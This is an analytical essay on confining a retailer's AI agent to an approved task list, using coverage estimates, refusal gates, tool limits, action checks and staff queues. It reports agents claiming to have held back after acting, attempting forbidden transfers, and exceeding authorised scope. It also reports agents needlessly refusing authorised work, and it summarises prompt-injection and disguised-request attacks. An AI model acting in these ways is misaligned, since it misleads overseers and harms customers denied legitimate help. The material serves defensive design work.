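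Pairwise testing also depends on how testers divide up each condition. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) calls the assumption behind this the uniformity hypothesis, which holds that the result of a test doesn't depend on which value within a range the tester picks. In a test of a car's brakes, either 35 km/h or 72 km/h might represent the range from 30 to 80 km/h. For the retailer, one Polish message has to represent all Polish messages, including those with slang or spelling mistakes, even though a language model may well respond differently to those.

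Wiesbrock and Großmann report that simple experiments showed this kind of partitioning is insufficient for machine learning systems. They want test cases that are complete, numerous enough for statistical conclusions, and representative of real conditions. A pairwise set is not representative, because it includes rare values about as often as common ones, so its pass rate doesn't estimate the pass rate in real use. Their method is for systems such as object detectors, and they leave generative systems for later work.

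Agents vary from run to run, so if a combination fails one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. To rule out a 5% failure rate on each of 24 combinations at 95% confidence, testers would need to run each one 59 times without a failure, or 1,416 runs in all. NIST's findings also come from conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026) says the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, and that earlier uses of the method in deep learning aimed to vary the tests rather than to predict how combinations affect a model.

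Pairwise tests are still useful alongside the 2,995 random runs, because random sampling often misses rare pairs. If 1% of messages are in Polish, 1% concern orders with a discount code, and the two are unrelated, 2,995 random messages have only about a 26% chance of including a Polish message about a discounted order. Testers can check which of the 448 pairs are absent from the random runs and write extra tests for those.

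### Scenario coverage in driving

Developers of automated vehicles have a similar problem when they choose test scenarios. *SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in a vehicle's operational design domain. It also says that exposing a vehicle to every unsafe event is usually impractical.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, show how much the result depends on the measure. They took drone recordings of traffic at six places on German motorways and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They then checked whether each category included examples with each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

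By that measure, coverage was 100%, even when ten examples were required of every tag in every category. But only about 75% of the recorded time fell within at least one scenario. In the other 25%, no nearby vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories described. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have brought coverage of the recorded time to 100%.

The retailer could make the same two checks by confirming that every entry has at least ten tests in each language its customers use, and by searching the log for requests that fit none of its kinds of request. A list that omits a quarter of what customers want could still score 100% on the first check.

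Coverage can also easily reach 100% without being informative if the categories are too broad. de Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment of every trip while leaving out important details. False matches inflate coverage too. If 5% of the requests that the retailer counts as approved break a condition of their entry, its true coverage is 76% instead of 80%.

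### Demand on the day of a fault

The coverage figures so far describe an ordinary day, but the retailer will use the list when something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent has charged some customers twice, and 5,000 of them write in to ask why. No entry on the list covers this question. The list would then cover 8,000 of 15,000 requests, or 53%. Kinds of request absent from the ordinary log would make up 5,600 of the total, or 37%, instead of the 6% the retailer had estimated.

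Recalculating $f_1/n$ from that day's log wouldn't reveal the problem. The 5,000 complaints are all of one kind, so none of them counts as a kind that appeared once, and the estimate would be 600/15,000 = 4%. That is a fair estimate of how often further new kinds of request will appear, but it leaves out the complaints, a new kind that has already appeared.

Demand can also change because people who would normally call use the chat when the phone lines are busy, or because customers reword requests the agent declined and try again. An ordinary log may also leave out information that matters in an emergency. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which they define as the data having no missing values. A log that records every chat but not the phone calls that followed could have high coverage and still not show the most urgent cases.

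The driving literature recognises the general problem but offers little help in measuring it. *OpenODD*, a format proposed by the automotive standards association ASAM, warns against confusing the conditions a vehicle was designed for with real-world conditions, which will usually differ. De Gelder and colleagues leave how to measure that difference to future research. Neither source examines how demand changes after a fault.

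The retailer can calculate coverage separately for its ordinary logs, for logs from past incidents, and for a few plausible emergencies, such as a payment fault, a delivery strike or a product recall. In the double-charging example, adding one entry that lets the agent pass on a notice written by staff would cover the 5,000 complaints and raise coverage from 53% to 87%. That entry would add almost nothing to coverage on an ordinary day, so an operator choosing tasks by their normal volume would leave it out.

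### Whether a finite list can be complete

There is a general argument that no finite list can cover everything, even with better logs. ASAM accepts a version of this argument for driving, reasoning that nobody can specify every aspect of an open environment beforehand.

McAllester and Schapire note that if infinitely many kinds of request have some chance of occurring, any finite sample will miss some of them. The kinds must have different correct outcomes, because a million wordings of "Where's my parcel?" can all fall under one entry. Language does seem to allow infinitely many such kinds, since a customer can always add another condition, such as "Refund the kettle unless the toaster arrives by Friday, in which case exchange it."

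Even a list that was complete when the retailer wrote it becomes less complete as the world changes. A new product, a change in consumer law or a new type of fraud can create requests that nobody could have made the month before. Testers could also run all 65,536 combinations of their eight conditions and still miss a ninth that nobody thought to describe, such as the rare string of characters that caused errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

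However, an incomplete list can still give a definite answer about every request, since anything that no entry names is off-list. ASAM similarly says that a list of driving attributes can never be exhaustive, but that every description of an ODD should place each attribute on the reference list either inside or outside the boundary. The argument therefore shows that some customers will always need help from elsewhere, but not that the agent's permissions have to be vague.

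The argument fails when the retailer controls what customers can send. Suppose it replaces the free-text box with a form of eight menus, each with four options, in the restricted mode. The form can produce only 65,536 different inputs, and at one run per second the agent could be tested on all of them in about 18 hours. The missing mass can also fall to practically zero. Chang and colleagues point out that with a finite number of equally likely kinds, a large enough sample will probably include all of them several times. With 1,000 such kinds, the expected missing mass after 10,000 requests is about 0.005%, compared with 6% for the retailer's free-text service.

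Even with a closed form, the agent may respond differently to the same input, and its result may depend on the date or the contents of the order database. A task that fits into eight menus may also be simple enough for an ordinary program to handle without a language model. The form covers 100% of the requests it accepts, but a customer whose heater is smoking will find no option for that and will have to phone.

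## Checking each request against the list

The estimate of 8 failures a day under the approved list depended on a perfect gate. A real gate sometimes lets through an off-list request (a false accept) or turns away an approved one (a false reject).

Suppose the retailer's gate admits 5% of the 2,000 off-list requests, or 100, and rejects 3% of the 8,000 approved ones, or 240. The agent then handles 7,760 approved requests and 100 off-list ones. At the failure rates used earlier, 0.1% and 5%, it produces

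$$7{,}760 \times 0.001 + 100 \times 0.05 = 7.76 + 5 \approx 12.8$$

expected failures a day. This is far fewer than the 108 of the unrestricted service, but about 60% more than a perfect gate would leave. Off-list requests are only 1.3% of the traffic the gate admits, yet they cause 39% of the failures. Another 2,140 customers need help from somewhere else, including 240 whom the agent was approved to serve.

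An operator can usually make a gate stricter if it tolerates more false rejects. If the retailer halved its false accepts to 50 and doubled its false rejects to 480, failures would fall to about 10 a day, but it would send 88 more approved customers to staff for every failure it avoided. That is probably worthwhile if the typical failure is a refund to a thief, but not if it is a wrong delivery date.

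The estimate of 12.8 failures could easily be too low. The gate and the agent may misread the same messages, so the requests that slip through may be the ones the agent handles worst. If the agent failed on half of those 100 requests, the total would be about 58. The total also depends on how many requests are off-list. On the day of the double charges, when 7,000 of 15,000 requests were off-list, the same gate would admit 350 of them, and the agent would fail about 25 times.

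### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest check is to instruct the agent to do the approved tasks and decline everything else. The same model then both checks the requests and does the work. It reads the whole conversation, including anything a customer has written to get round the rules, and the only sign of its decision is whether it goes ahead with the task.

Telling small models to refuse unlisted tasks worked badly a few years ago. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a list of approved task types and told it to refuse all others. With six types of classification and writing on the list, it refused 42% of requests of unfamiliar kinds and 10% of approved requests. With mathematics and program execution on the list, it refused 28% of unfamiliar requests and 16% of approved ones.

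Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested newer models. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, with lists of what each could and could not do, a reply for off-topic questions, and examples. The off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions. Another model then rewrote each one to look as if it belonged to the agent's subject, without changing the answer. A customer of the retailer might similarly write, "I'm returning a kettle with a copper element. Does copper melt at a higher temperature than iron?" The results in English were:

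| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models did much better than Mistral-7B had, although the two tests used different questions. But a high refusal rate on plain questions did not predict a high rate on disguised ones. If 100 of the retailer's 2,000 off-list requests were disguised, a gate with GPT-5's error rates would admit about 37 of them and about 31 of the other 1,900. People who disguise a request are also more likely to want something the retailer would refuse.

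An operator could not have predicted the results from a model's size or design either. One version of Qwen-3 refused 96.5% of plain off-topic questions normally but 37.9% when it reasoned step by step. Another version's refusal rate rose from 81.9% to 99.5% with step-by-step reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The larger weakness of this evidence is that even the disguised questions are exam questions, which are nothing like the requests that would be hardest for a retailer's gate to classify. Those are requests very close to an approved task, such as a refund on a gift card. A retailer therefore has to test its gate on its own examples of requests that fall just outside the list.

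An instruction in the prompt can also become less reliable after the model makes a mistake. Lei and colleagues began conversations with a human-resources agent with a disguised question that a model had already answered, then asked more disguised questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for these questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral 24B's from 93% to 29%. Clearing the conversation after each task, which the retailer may already do for other reasons, would remove the earlier mistake from the model's context.

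Lei and colleagues also added a reminder after each question, telling the model to forget the text above and follow its original instructions. The reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of on-topic ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, it raised refusals of disguised questions from 37.3% to 93.8% but cut acceptance of on-topic questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. At that rate, the retailer would turn away about 3,470 approved requests a day.

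AI agents also have trouble staying within written limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks that specified what they were allowed to attack. The models stayed within those limits at estimated rates ranging from 34.4% to 86.7%. The pilot had only 30 tasks, and agents may be more likely to cross a boundary when breaking into systems than when doing customer service.

### Training the model to refuse

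An operator can instead train the model further to make these refusals. The gate still takes the conversation as input and acts through the model's reply, but it depends less on the model following an instruction. Yunis and colleagues compared several such training methods and kept the instruction in place for all of them.

In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on correct answers to approved requests and on the sentence "I cannot answer that" for the rest. In preference training, they showed it both replies to each request and marked which was better. The circuit-breaker method works on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts text into. For an approved request, training keeps these close to their original values. For a rejected request, it pushes them towards a right angle to the original representations, which makes the model's output break down.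 The retailer's software would have to recognise the broken output and replace it with a readable reply for the customer.

The table gives their results for the list of six classification and writing tasks, then for mathematics and programming. The last two columns apply the error rates from the six-task list to the retailer's 10,000 requests.

| Method | Unfamiliar requests refused | Approved requests refused | Retailer's failures a day | Approved customers turned away a day |
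|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 42%, 28% | 10%, 16% | 65 | 800 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28%, 52% | 1%, 0% | 80 | 80 |
| Preference training | 54%, 78% | 1%, 1% | 54 | 80 |
| Circuit breakers | 79%, 96% | 10%, 16% | 28 | 800 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54%, 64% | 7%, 26% | 53 | 560 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated false rejects and made the model better at the approved tasks. But on the six-task list, the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar requests than the model given only the instruction, even though it refused 95% of new requests of the kinds it had trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise those kinds, not that everything outside the list was forbidden. Circuit breakers generalised better, but they kept all the false rejects of the instruction, and their 79% result had a spread of 23 percentage points either way.

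The variety of rejected examples mattered more than their number. When the training data contained only a few kinds of rejected task, circuit breakers had the advantage, but supervised fine-tuning became much stronger as Yunis and colleagues added more kinds. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. The retailer should therefore take a few examples from each of the 760 off-list kinds in its log instead of thousands from the most common ones. It still cannot include examples from the missing mass, about 6% of requests.

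Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and preference training mainly altered the model's representations of the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers altered those of the whole prompt. They suggest this may be why circuit breakers held up better against prompts written to defeat the gate. However, circuit breakers were difficult to tune, and small changes in the length of training could change the results greatly.

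These were small models, and newer ones may generalise better from the same training. A more lasting problem for a restricted mode is that training takes time and changes the model. If engineers find a fault in the returns database and want to remove three entries from the list, they can't wait for a retrained model and new 2,995-run tests. The retailer would need to prepare and test the refusing version in advance, and use some other gate to enforce late changes to the list.

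### A separate classifier

A classifier can decide whether a request is on the list, instead of leaving that to the agent. It reads the request and outputs a category, such as "refund entry" or "off-list", and the software passes the request to the agent only if the category matches an entry on the list. The agent never sees the rejected requests, so nothing in them can persuade it to act.

Yunis and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier network that reads the internal state of an unchanged language model. It averages the model's representations of the prompt within each layer, joins the averages, and uses the result to accept or reject the request. On the six-task list, it refused 91% of unfamiliar requests, the best result, but also 19% of approved ones. On the other list, it refused 93% of unfamiliar requests, close to the best result, and 4% of approved ones. At the six-task rates,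 the retailer would have about 15 failures a day but would turn away 1,520 customers with approved requests.

The probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually lacks, and it did worse on smaller models. It may also share faults with the agent. If the retailer switched modes because the model handles Polish poorly, a probe that reads the same model's representations may misclassify Polish requests too. A classifier built on a different model is less likely to make the same mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still share some.

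A classifier can detect only what is evident from the text it reads. *ELOQ* (Peng, Nian and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that look relevant to a document but have no answer in it. One example asks how a player's catching ability influenced an American football team's decision to select him, but the article never discusses that decision. A customer might similarly ask whether the returns policy covers items bought at the Leeds shop. That looks like the approved task "explain the returns policy", but if the policy doesn't mention shops, the agent may invent an answer. To detect this, a classifier would have to read the policy as well as the customer's message.

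Their method of writing such questions could also help the retailer test its gate. They had a language model extract the claims in a news article, hid about a third of the claims at a time, and asked the model to fill the gaps without seeing the article. They kept the invented claims that the article didn't support and turned each into a question. People checked 216 questions, including ordinary answerable ones for comparison, and confirmed the intended label for 94.9%. The retailer could hide one condition of its refund entry at a time and have a model fill the gap. If it hid "original card only", the model might write "any card on the account", which the retailer could use to write a near miss to try on the gate. Nobody has tested the method on task lists, so staff would need to check the results.

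### A limited set of tools

Removing a tool is more reliable than asking an agent not to use it, provided that the surrounding software blocks every other route to the tool. A gate that removes tools doesn't have to interpret the request. In its simplest form, it uses a table of the tools allowed for each task on the list, and it errs when that table is wrong or allows more tools than a task needs.

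Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a version that changes the available tools at every step, which they call risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorization it requires. The software looks for the lowest-scoring chain of tools $\pi$ from the current state to the goal, where

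$$\text{score}(\pi) = \text{cost of the tools} + \lambda \times \text{their total risk}$$

Reading has a risk score of 0, changes that are easy to reverse score 1, and irreversible actions such as sending money score 4. The software shows the agent only the next tool in the chain, and shows a risky tool only when the record contains the required authorization. If it is missing, the software offers a step that can establish it or asks for human help. The retailer could use this to hide the refund tool until the warehouse scan arrives.

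Iyer and Babu's test set, RiskGate, has 182 simulated office tasks and 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before it has authorization. They attacked these tasks with prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward a thread to a stranger. They tried three wordings per task, for 240 trials per method with each of seven models. Under an older method that ignored risk, every model called the forbidden tool in 25% of trials. With the new gate, no model called it, and the models still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

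Such uniform results mostly reflect the design of the test. Exactly 20 of the 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut under the older method, and the software forced the models to choose a tool whenever possible. The experiment therefore confirms that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but provides little evidence of how well models judge requests.

The gate can also make the system less useful if the operator sets $\lambda$ badly. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the software chose short routes through risky tools, then withheld those tools for lack of authorization. Half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed, and overall completion fell to 89%. At $\lambda = 2$, it took the longer authorized routes and completed every task. Neither setting let an attack through, so an operator that counted only blocked attacks would not have noticed the problem.

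Even a perfectly chosen set of tools can't ensure that the agent does only approved tasks. The same refund tool works for a returned kettle and for a box of biscuits, which the refund entry excludes. The agent can also do some off-list tasks without any tools. If a customer asks whether those biscuits contain nuts, an agent with no tools can still give a wrong answer. Iyer and Babu list further gaps, including wrong details passed to a permitted tool and misuse of a tool after proper authorization. The defence fails if an attacker can forge the authorization.

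### A check on each action

An approved request can still lead to a harmful action. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in simulated project folders and found harmful outcomes in 68.3% of runs where the request was innocent and there was no attacker. A classifier would have been right to approve those requests. The harm came from how the agents carried them out, so a check of only the first message would miss it.

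A check on each action examines the tool the agent has requested and the details it would pass, then allows or blocks the action before it takes effect. If a fixed program makes the decision, the check is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. That result may still be wrong, and a mistake in the rules will repeat every time, although engineers can find it by reading the rules.

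*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives an example that no list of permitted tools can handle. A user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets, and report an issue in a named software repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to report the issue in an attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools would allow this, because the agent has permission to create issues, but it would break the rule that only the user may choose the repository. The agent could also break this rule without an attacker, by mistaking a table heading for the repository's name.

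The IntentCap system gives the agent a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each action. Four sources can contribute to a lease: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool description, and data found during the task. Each field of the lease belongs to exactly one source. In the example, the repository must come from the user, while the text of the issue may draw on the PDFs. A language model proposes the lease, but a fixed program checks where each value came from and whether the lease stays within what the user authorized. A lease to create one issue expires after one use.

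Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four sets of agent tests, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate comparison. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have denied, so keeping the sources separate mattered on these events. But replaying recorded events is easier than stopping an attacker who can adapt to the checker. Zheng and colleagues leave live attacks and the delay the checks would cause to future work.

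Live tests of a similar idea show a larger drop in task completion. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts each proposed action into a short record of facts, such as whether a payment address came from an untrusted email, and compares the record with fixed rules. A language model fills in some of these fields, so a misreading can lead to a wrong decision. The researchers developed the rules on half of a benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rules cut successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 76.7% to 60%. With four rival defences, completion was between 0% and 30%.

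Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 tasks came under attack, the rules would prevent about 8 successful attacks and leave about 1,650 more ordinary tasks unfinished. Another model, Qwen3.6-flash, completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with or without the rules. Because the loss differs between models, the operator has to measure it on its own system.

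When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on one benchmark to another, no attack succeeded, but ordinary task completion fell to 10%, compared with 60% for rules developed on the second benchmark. This poor transfer is less of a problem for an approved list than for a general assistant, because the retailer knows its 40 tasks in advance and can write rules for each.

A gate can also refer unclear cases to a person. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) drafts rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, and the user confirms them. The software then blocks forbidden actions, allows permitted ones, and asks a person about the rest. For a task that summarises blog posts, the rules might let the agent read one website and save the result in one folder. If a post told the agent to send the user's private login key to a stranger, the software would block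 the command.

ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks stopped across five models from 56.7% to 86.7% on a benchmark of poisoned instruction files, and from 62.1% to 89.5% on one of poisoned tool descriptions. To make the tests repeatable, Zhao and colleagues denied every action that would have gone to a person for approval. The results therefore apply to a very strict user, and someone who approves requests by reflex would get less protection.

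All these systems trust the user and defend against hostile material from elsewhere. A retailer can't trust the user, because the customer may be a thief. If the customer's message could set the destination of a refund, the lease would let the money go to a stolen account. The refund entry avoids this by taking the card from the order record. In a retailer's version of a lease, the approved list would also have to limit what anyone can authorize.

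### Combining the gates

The refund entry needs more than one gate because its conditions are of different kinds. If a customer writes, "I've returned the kettle. Please refund it," and the kettle arrived 34 days ago, a classifier that reads the message won't detect a problem, but a program that checks the order record will detect that the 30-day limit has passed. Another customer might write, "I've returned the kettle because it burnt my hand. Please refund it." The entry excludes requests that mention an injury, and only a gate that interprets the message can detect this one, since the order record may satisfy every numerical condition.

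The error rate of combined gates depends on which requests each gate can check. Suppose that, of the 100 off-list requests the retailer's classifier admits, half are for an action and half are only for information. If a check on actions stopped 80% of the first group and wrongly blocked nothing, 60 off-list requests would remain, and expected failures would fall from 12.8 to about 10.8 a day. An operator that multiplied the two error rates would expect only 20 requests to remain, because it would overlook the 50 that involve no action to check.

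The retailer could bring those 50 under the same check by having the agent choose from replies that staff wrote beforehand, each tied to an entry on the list. A program could then treat sending a reply like any other action and block replies that don't belong to the current task. This would prevent the agent from inventing allergy advice, but also from explaining a late parcel in words that staff hadn't prepared.

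## Handling requests that fall outside the list

The retailer's gate turns away 2,140 customers a day, 1,900 with off-list requests and 240 with approved requests that it misclassified. These refusals prevent errors by the agent but leave the customers' problems unsolved. An operator that counts only the agent's failures will think refusal is safe, because its figures leave out the harm to refused customers.

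A fairer comparison includes the harm $h$ of leaving a request unanswered. If the agent would fail with probability $p$, and a failure would cost $d$, refusing is better only when $h < pd$, which means $d > h/p$. In the earlier example, an ordinary off-list request cost the customer £2 if nobody dealt with it that day, and a stolen account cost £400. At the agent's usual off-list failure rate of 5%, refusing an ordinary request is better if a failure would cost more than £40. For a stolen account, the threshold is £8,000. If the fault has raised the failure rate to 50%, the thresholds fall to £4 and £800.

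After a fault, the operator rarely knows $p$, which is a good reason not to let the agent handle off-list requests. But where $h$ is large, the operator needs another way to handle them.

### Choosing what to do with a request

The system should refuse a request that nobody should carry out, such as one to send a £900 refund to a stranger's card. It can also refuse when the customer loses little or can easily get help elsewhere. It should refuse immediately and clearly, because a customer who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

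Some requests need only one more detail to match an entry. If a customer has returned two kettles and writes "Refund my kettle", the agent can ask which one. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends asking for only the missing detail and stating what the agent will do once it has it. If the agent can't confirm something in the records, the paper recommends making one limited check, then handing over to a person if the check fails.

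Postponing a request is reasonable when the harm grows slowly and the operator can promise a response time and keep to it. A customer with missing loyalty points can wait until Monday, but one who needs to cancel an order can't. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, considers a wait too long if it exceeds the time in which somebody can still undo the action. Staff still have to answer the request later, so postponing it doesn't save any work.

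A simpler system suits requests with few possible answers, as long as it doesn't depend on the faulty component. A web form can cancel an order without the agent, but not if the fault is in the order database. Microsoft includes this kind of fallback in its design guidance for AI products, and warns that a handover may come too late or go unnoticed. A customer who receives a link to the cancellation form might assume the agent has already cancelled the order.

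The remaining requests should go to a person, especially if they need judgement or a delay would cause harm. That person needs the agent's record of the case and a clear account of what is left to decide. Handing over a case is the least harmful option only if somebody is free to take it.

### When refusing or stopping injures someone

A customer might write that her son has eaten one of the retailer's biscuits and his lips are swelling. Allergy advice is off the list for good reason, but replying "I can't help with that" wastes time she may not have, and putting her in a queue could be fatal for the boy. The least harmful response is to alert staff immediately and send her a prewritten message telling her to call emergency services. A simple program can send this message because it doesn't depend on whether the biscuit contained nuts. False alarms do little harm, so the program should respond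 to anything that looks like an emergency.

Stopping a task partway through can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. An immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or physically interacting with someone.

A care robot might detect a fault while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. The patient may fall if the robot cuts power to its arms, and will hang in the air until somebody comes if it locks them. It is probably safer to lower the patient slowly onto the bed or the chair, whichever is closer, and then stop. Lowering a patient therefore has to be on the approved list even if lifting one isn't. Engineers have to test it from many points in the lift, using only the parts that are likely to survive a fault.

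Driverless cars have caused related problems by interfering with first responders. Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the US road-safety regulator had found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a robotaxi that sat in the road as an ambulance tried to reach a shooting, until a police officer got in and drove it away. The case shows that a stationary car can obstruct an emergency response, although the head of the ambulance service said that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient.

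A software agent may also need permission to finish or undo a task that the switch to restricted mode interrupts. In the earlier example, the exchange stops after the agent has cancelled the old order. The retailer can let the agent complete the exchange if the remaining step has been tested and the fault doesn't affect it. Otherwise, a separate program can restore the old order.

### How well agents recognise that they should not act

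The gate admits about 100 off-list requests a day, and the agent may be the last thing that can stop them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one version of each task, the agent should act. In the other, a single change to the instructions, records or tools gives it a good reason to refuse or ask a question. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%.

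Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the mean was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have done. They were about as likely to hold back from a task that would change records as from one that only asked for a report.

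Scores were highest (67%) when the agent lacked a tool it needed and lowest (28%) when two sources contradicted each other. Agents notice a missing tool fairly well, which is another reason to remove tools in a restricted mode.

In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took no forbidden action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. If this happened at the retailer, a customer might wait for a refund that nobody was working on. The retailer's software should therefore send staff every conversation that ends without a completed task, whether or not the agent asks for help. In another 2.6% of runs, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. Three models attempted a simulated $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the account didn't contain enough money.

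Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used language models to write the tasks and environments. Three people checked 100 pairs and rated 94–98% of them as well designed. The retailer can't assume that newer models will do better. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became worse at holding back while improving at completing tasks.

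*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that studies of whether agents stop don't measure whether they act outside their authorized scope, and vice versa. The retailer needs to measure both in the same test, since an agent could exceed its limits and then stop correctly.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether checks outside the model help. Their preliminary evaluation used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and software operations, which they developed from 24 human-written examples. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked a detail, confirmation or authorization that it needed. In the other 24, it had everything it needed and should have gone ahead.

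They tried seven models with no policy on when to pause, with a policy in the prompt, and with runtime checkpoints. Before each action, the checkpoints confirm that the required details are present and that the records are in the expected state. A separate model then judges whether the user has authorized the action. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or software blocked the action, followed by the share of authorized tasks completed:

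| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Runtime checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 79.2% | 83.3%, 4.2% | 90.0%, 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3%, 70.8% | 77.5%, 79.2% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8%, 91.7% | 63.3%, 83.3% | 87.5%, 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2%, 25.0% | 75.8%, 4.2% | 90.8%, 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 29.2% | 75.8%, 8.3% | 90.0%, 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 45.8% | 81.7%, 62.5% | 90.8%, 91.7% |
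| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2%, 54.2% | 77.5%, 66.7% | 88.3%, 83.3% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorized tasks, down from 19 without it. The Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. In a restricted mode, each needless refusal would add a customer to the staff queue. Checkpoints did better on both measures for most models, although Llama completed fewer authorized tasks with them than with no policy. Each task changes the completion rate by about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

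An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that false warnings in documents could make agents withhold legitimate work, and that instructions to put caution first could make the problem worse. The paper is a single-author preprint with small samples, but someone who planted a fake safety notice in the retailer's product descriptions might push thousands of approved requests into the staff queue. Having agents check such warnings against trusted records helped in Xiao's tests, though more for some models than others.

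### Staffing the queue

If staff need six minutes for each of the 2,140 diverted requests, the work takes 214 hours a day, or about 27 eight-hour shifts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing human review of AI output, tracks the backlog $Q_t$ in hours of work:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

Here $A_t$ is the new work that arrives in a day, and $K$ is the most that staff can do. With only 20 shifts, $K$ is 160 hours, so the backlog grows by 54 hours, or 540 requests, every day. If staff answer requests in order and nobody gives up, waiting times grow as follows:

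| End of day | Customers waiting | Wait for a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 2.7 working hours |
| 5 | 2,700 | 1.7 working days |
| 10 | 5,400 | 3.4 working days |

The real queue would probably be longer, because customers who hear nothing tend to write again.

Even 27 shifts leave almost no slack. *SARC* uses a standard formula for the average wait when requests arrive at random and handling times vary:

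$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $c$ is the number of staff, $\mu$ is the number of requests each can handle per hour, $\lambda$ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, and $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that a new request has to wait. If all the requests arrive during the same eight hours, $\lambda$ is 267.5 and $\mu$ is 10. With 27 staff, capacity exceeds arrivals by 2.5 requests an hour, $P_{\text{wait}}$ is about 0.94, and the average wait is $0.94/2.5$ hours, or about 23 minutes. With 30 staff, the average wait is under a minute.

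If the retailer can't find more staff, it can change the order in which they answer requests. On the first day with 20 shifts, answering requests in the order they arrive leaves a quarter of them until later, including about 13 of the 50 about stolen accounts. All 50 take only five hours, so staff could handle them first. But a person or a program would have to identify them, and thieves will also claim that their requests are urgent.

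The agent can also reduce the work by collecting the order number and the customer's account of the problem before handing over a case. If this cut the average handling time to four minutes, about 18 shifts would be enough. But agents shouldn't ask staff for help too freely. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share a limited supply of human attention. It finds that having more work to do while waiting can lead an agent to ask sooner, which increases the load on people. The paper also suggests that an agent keep looking for the answer while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds it.

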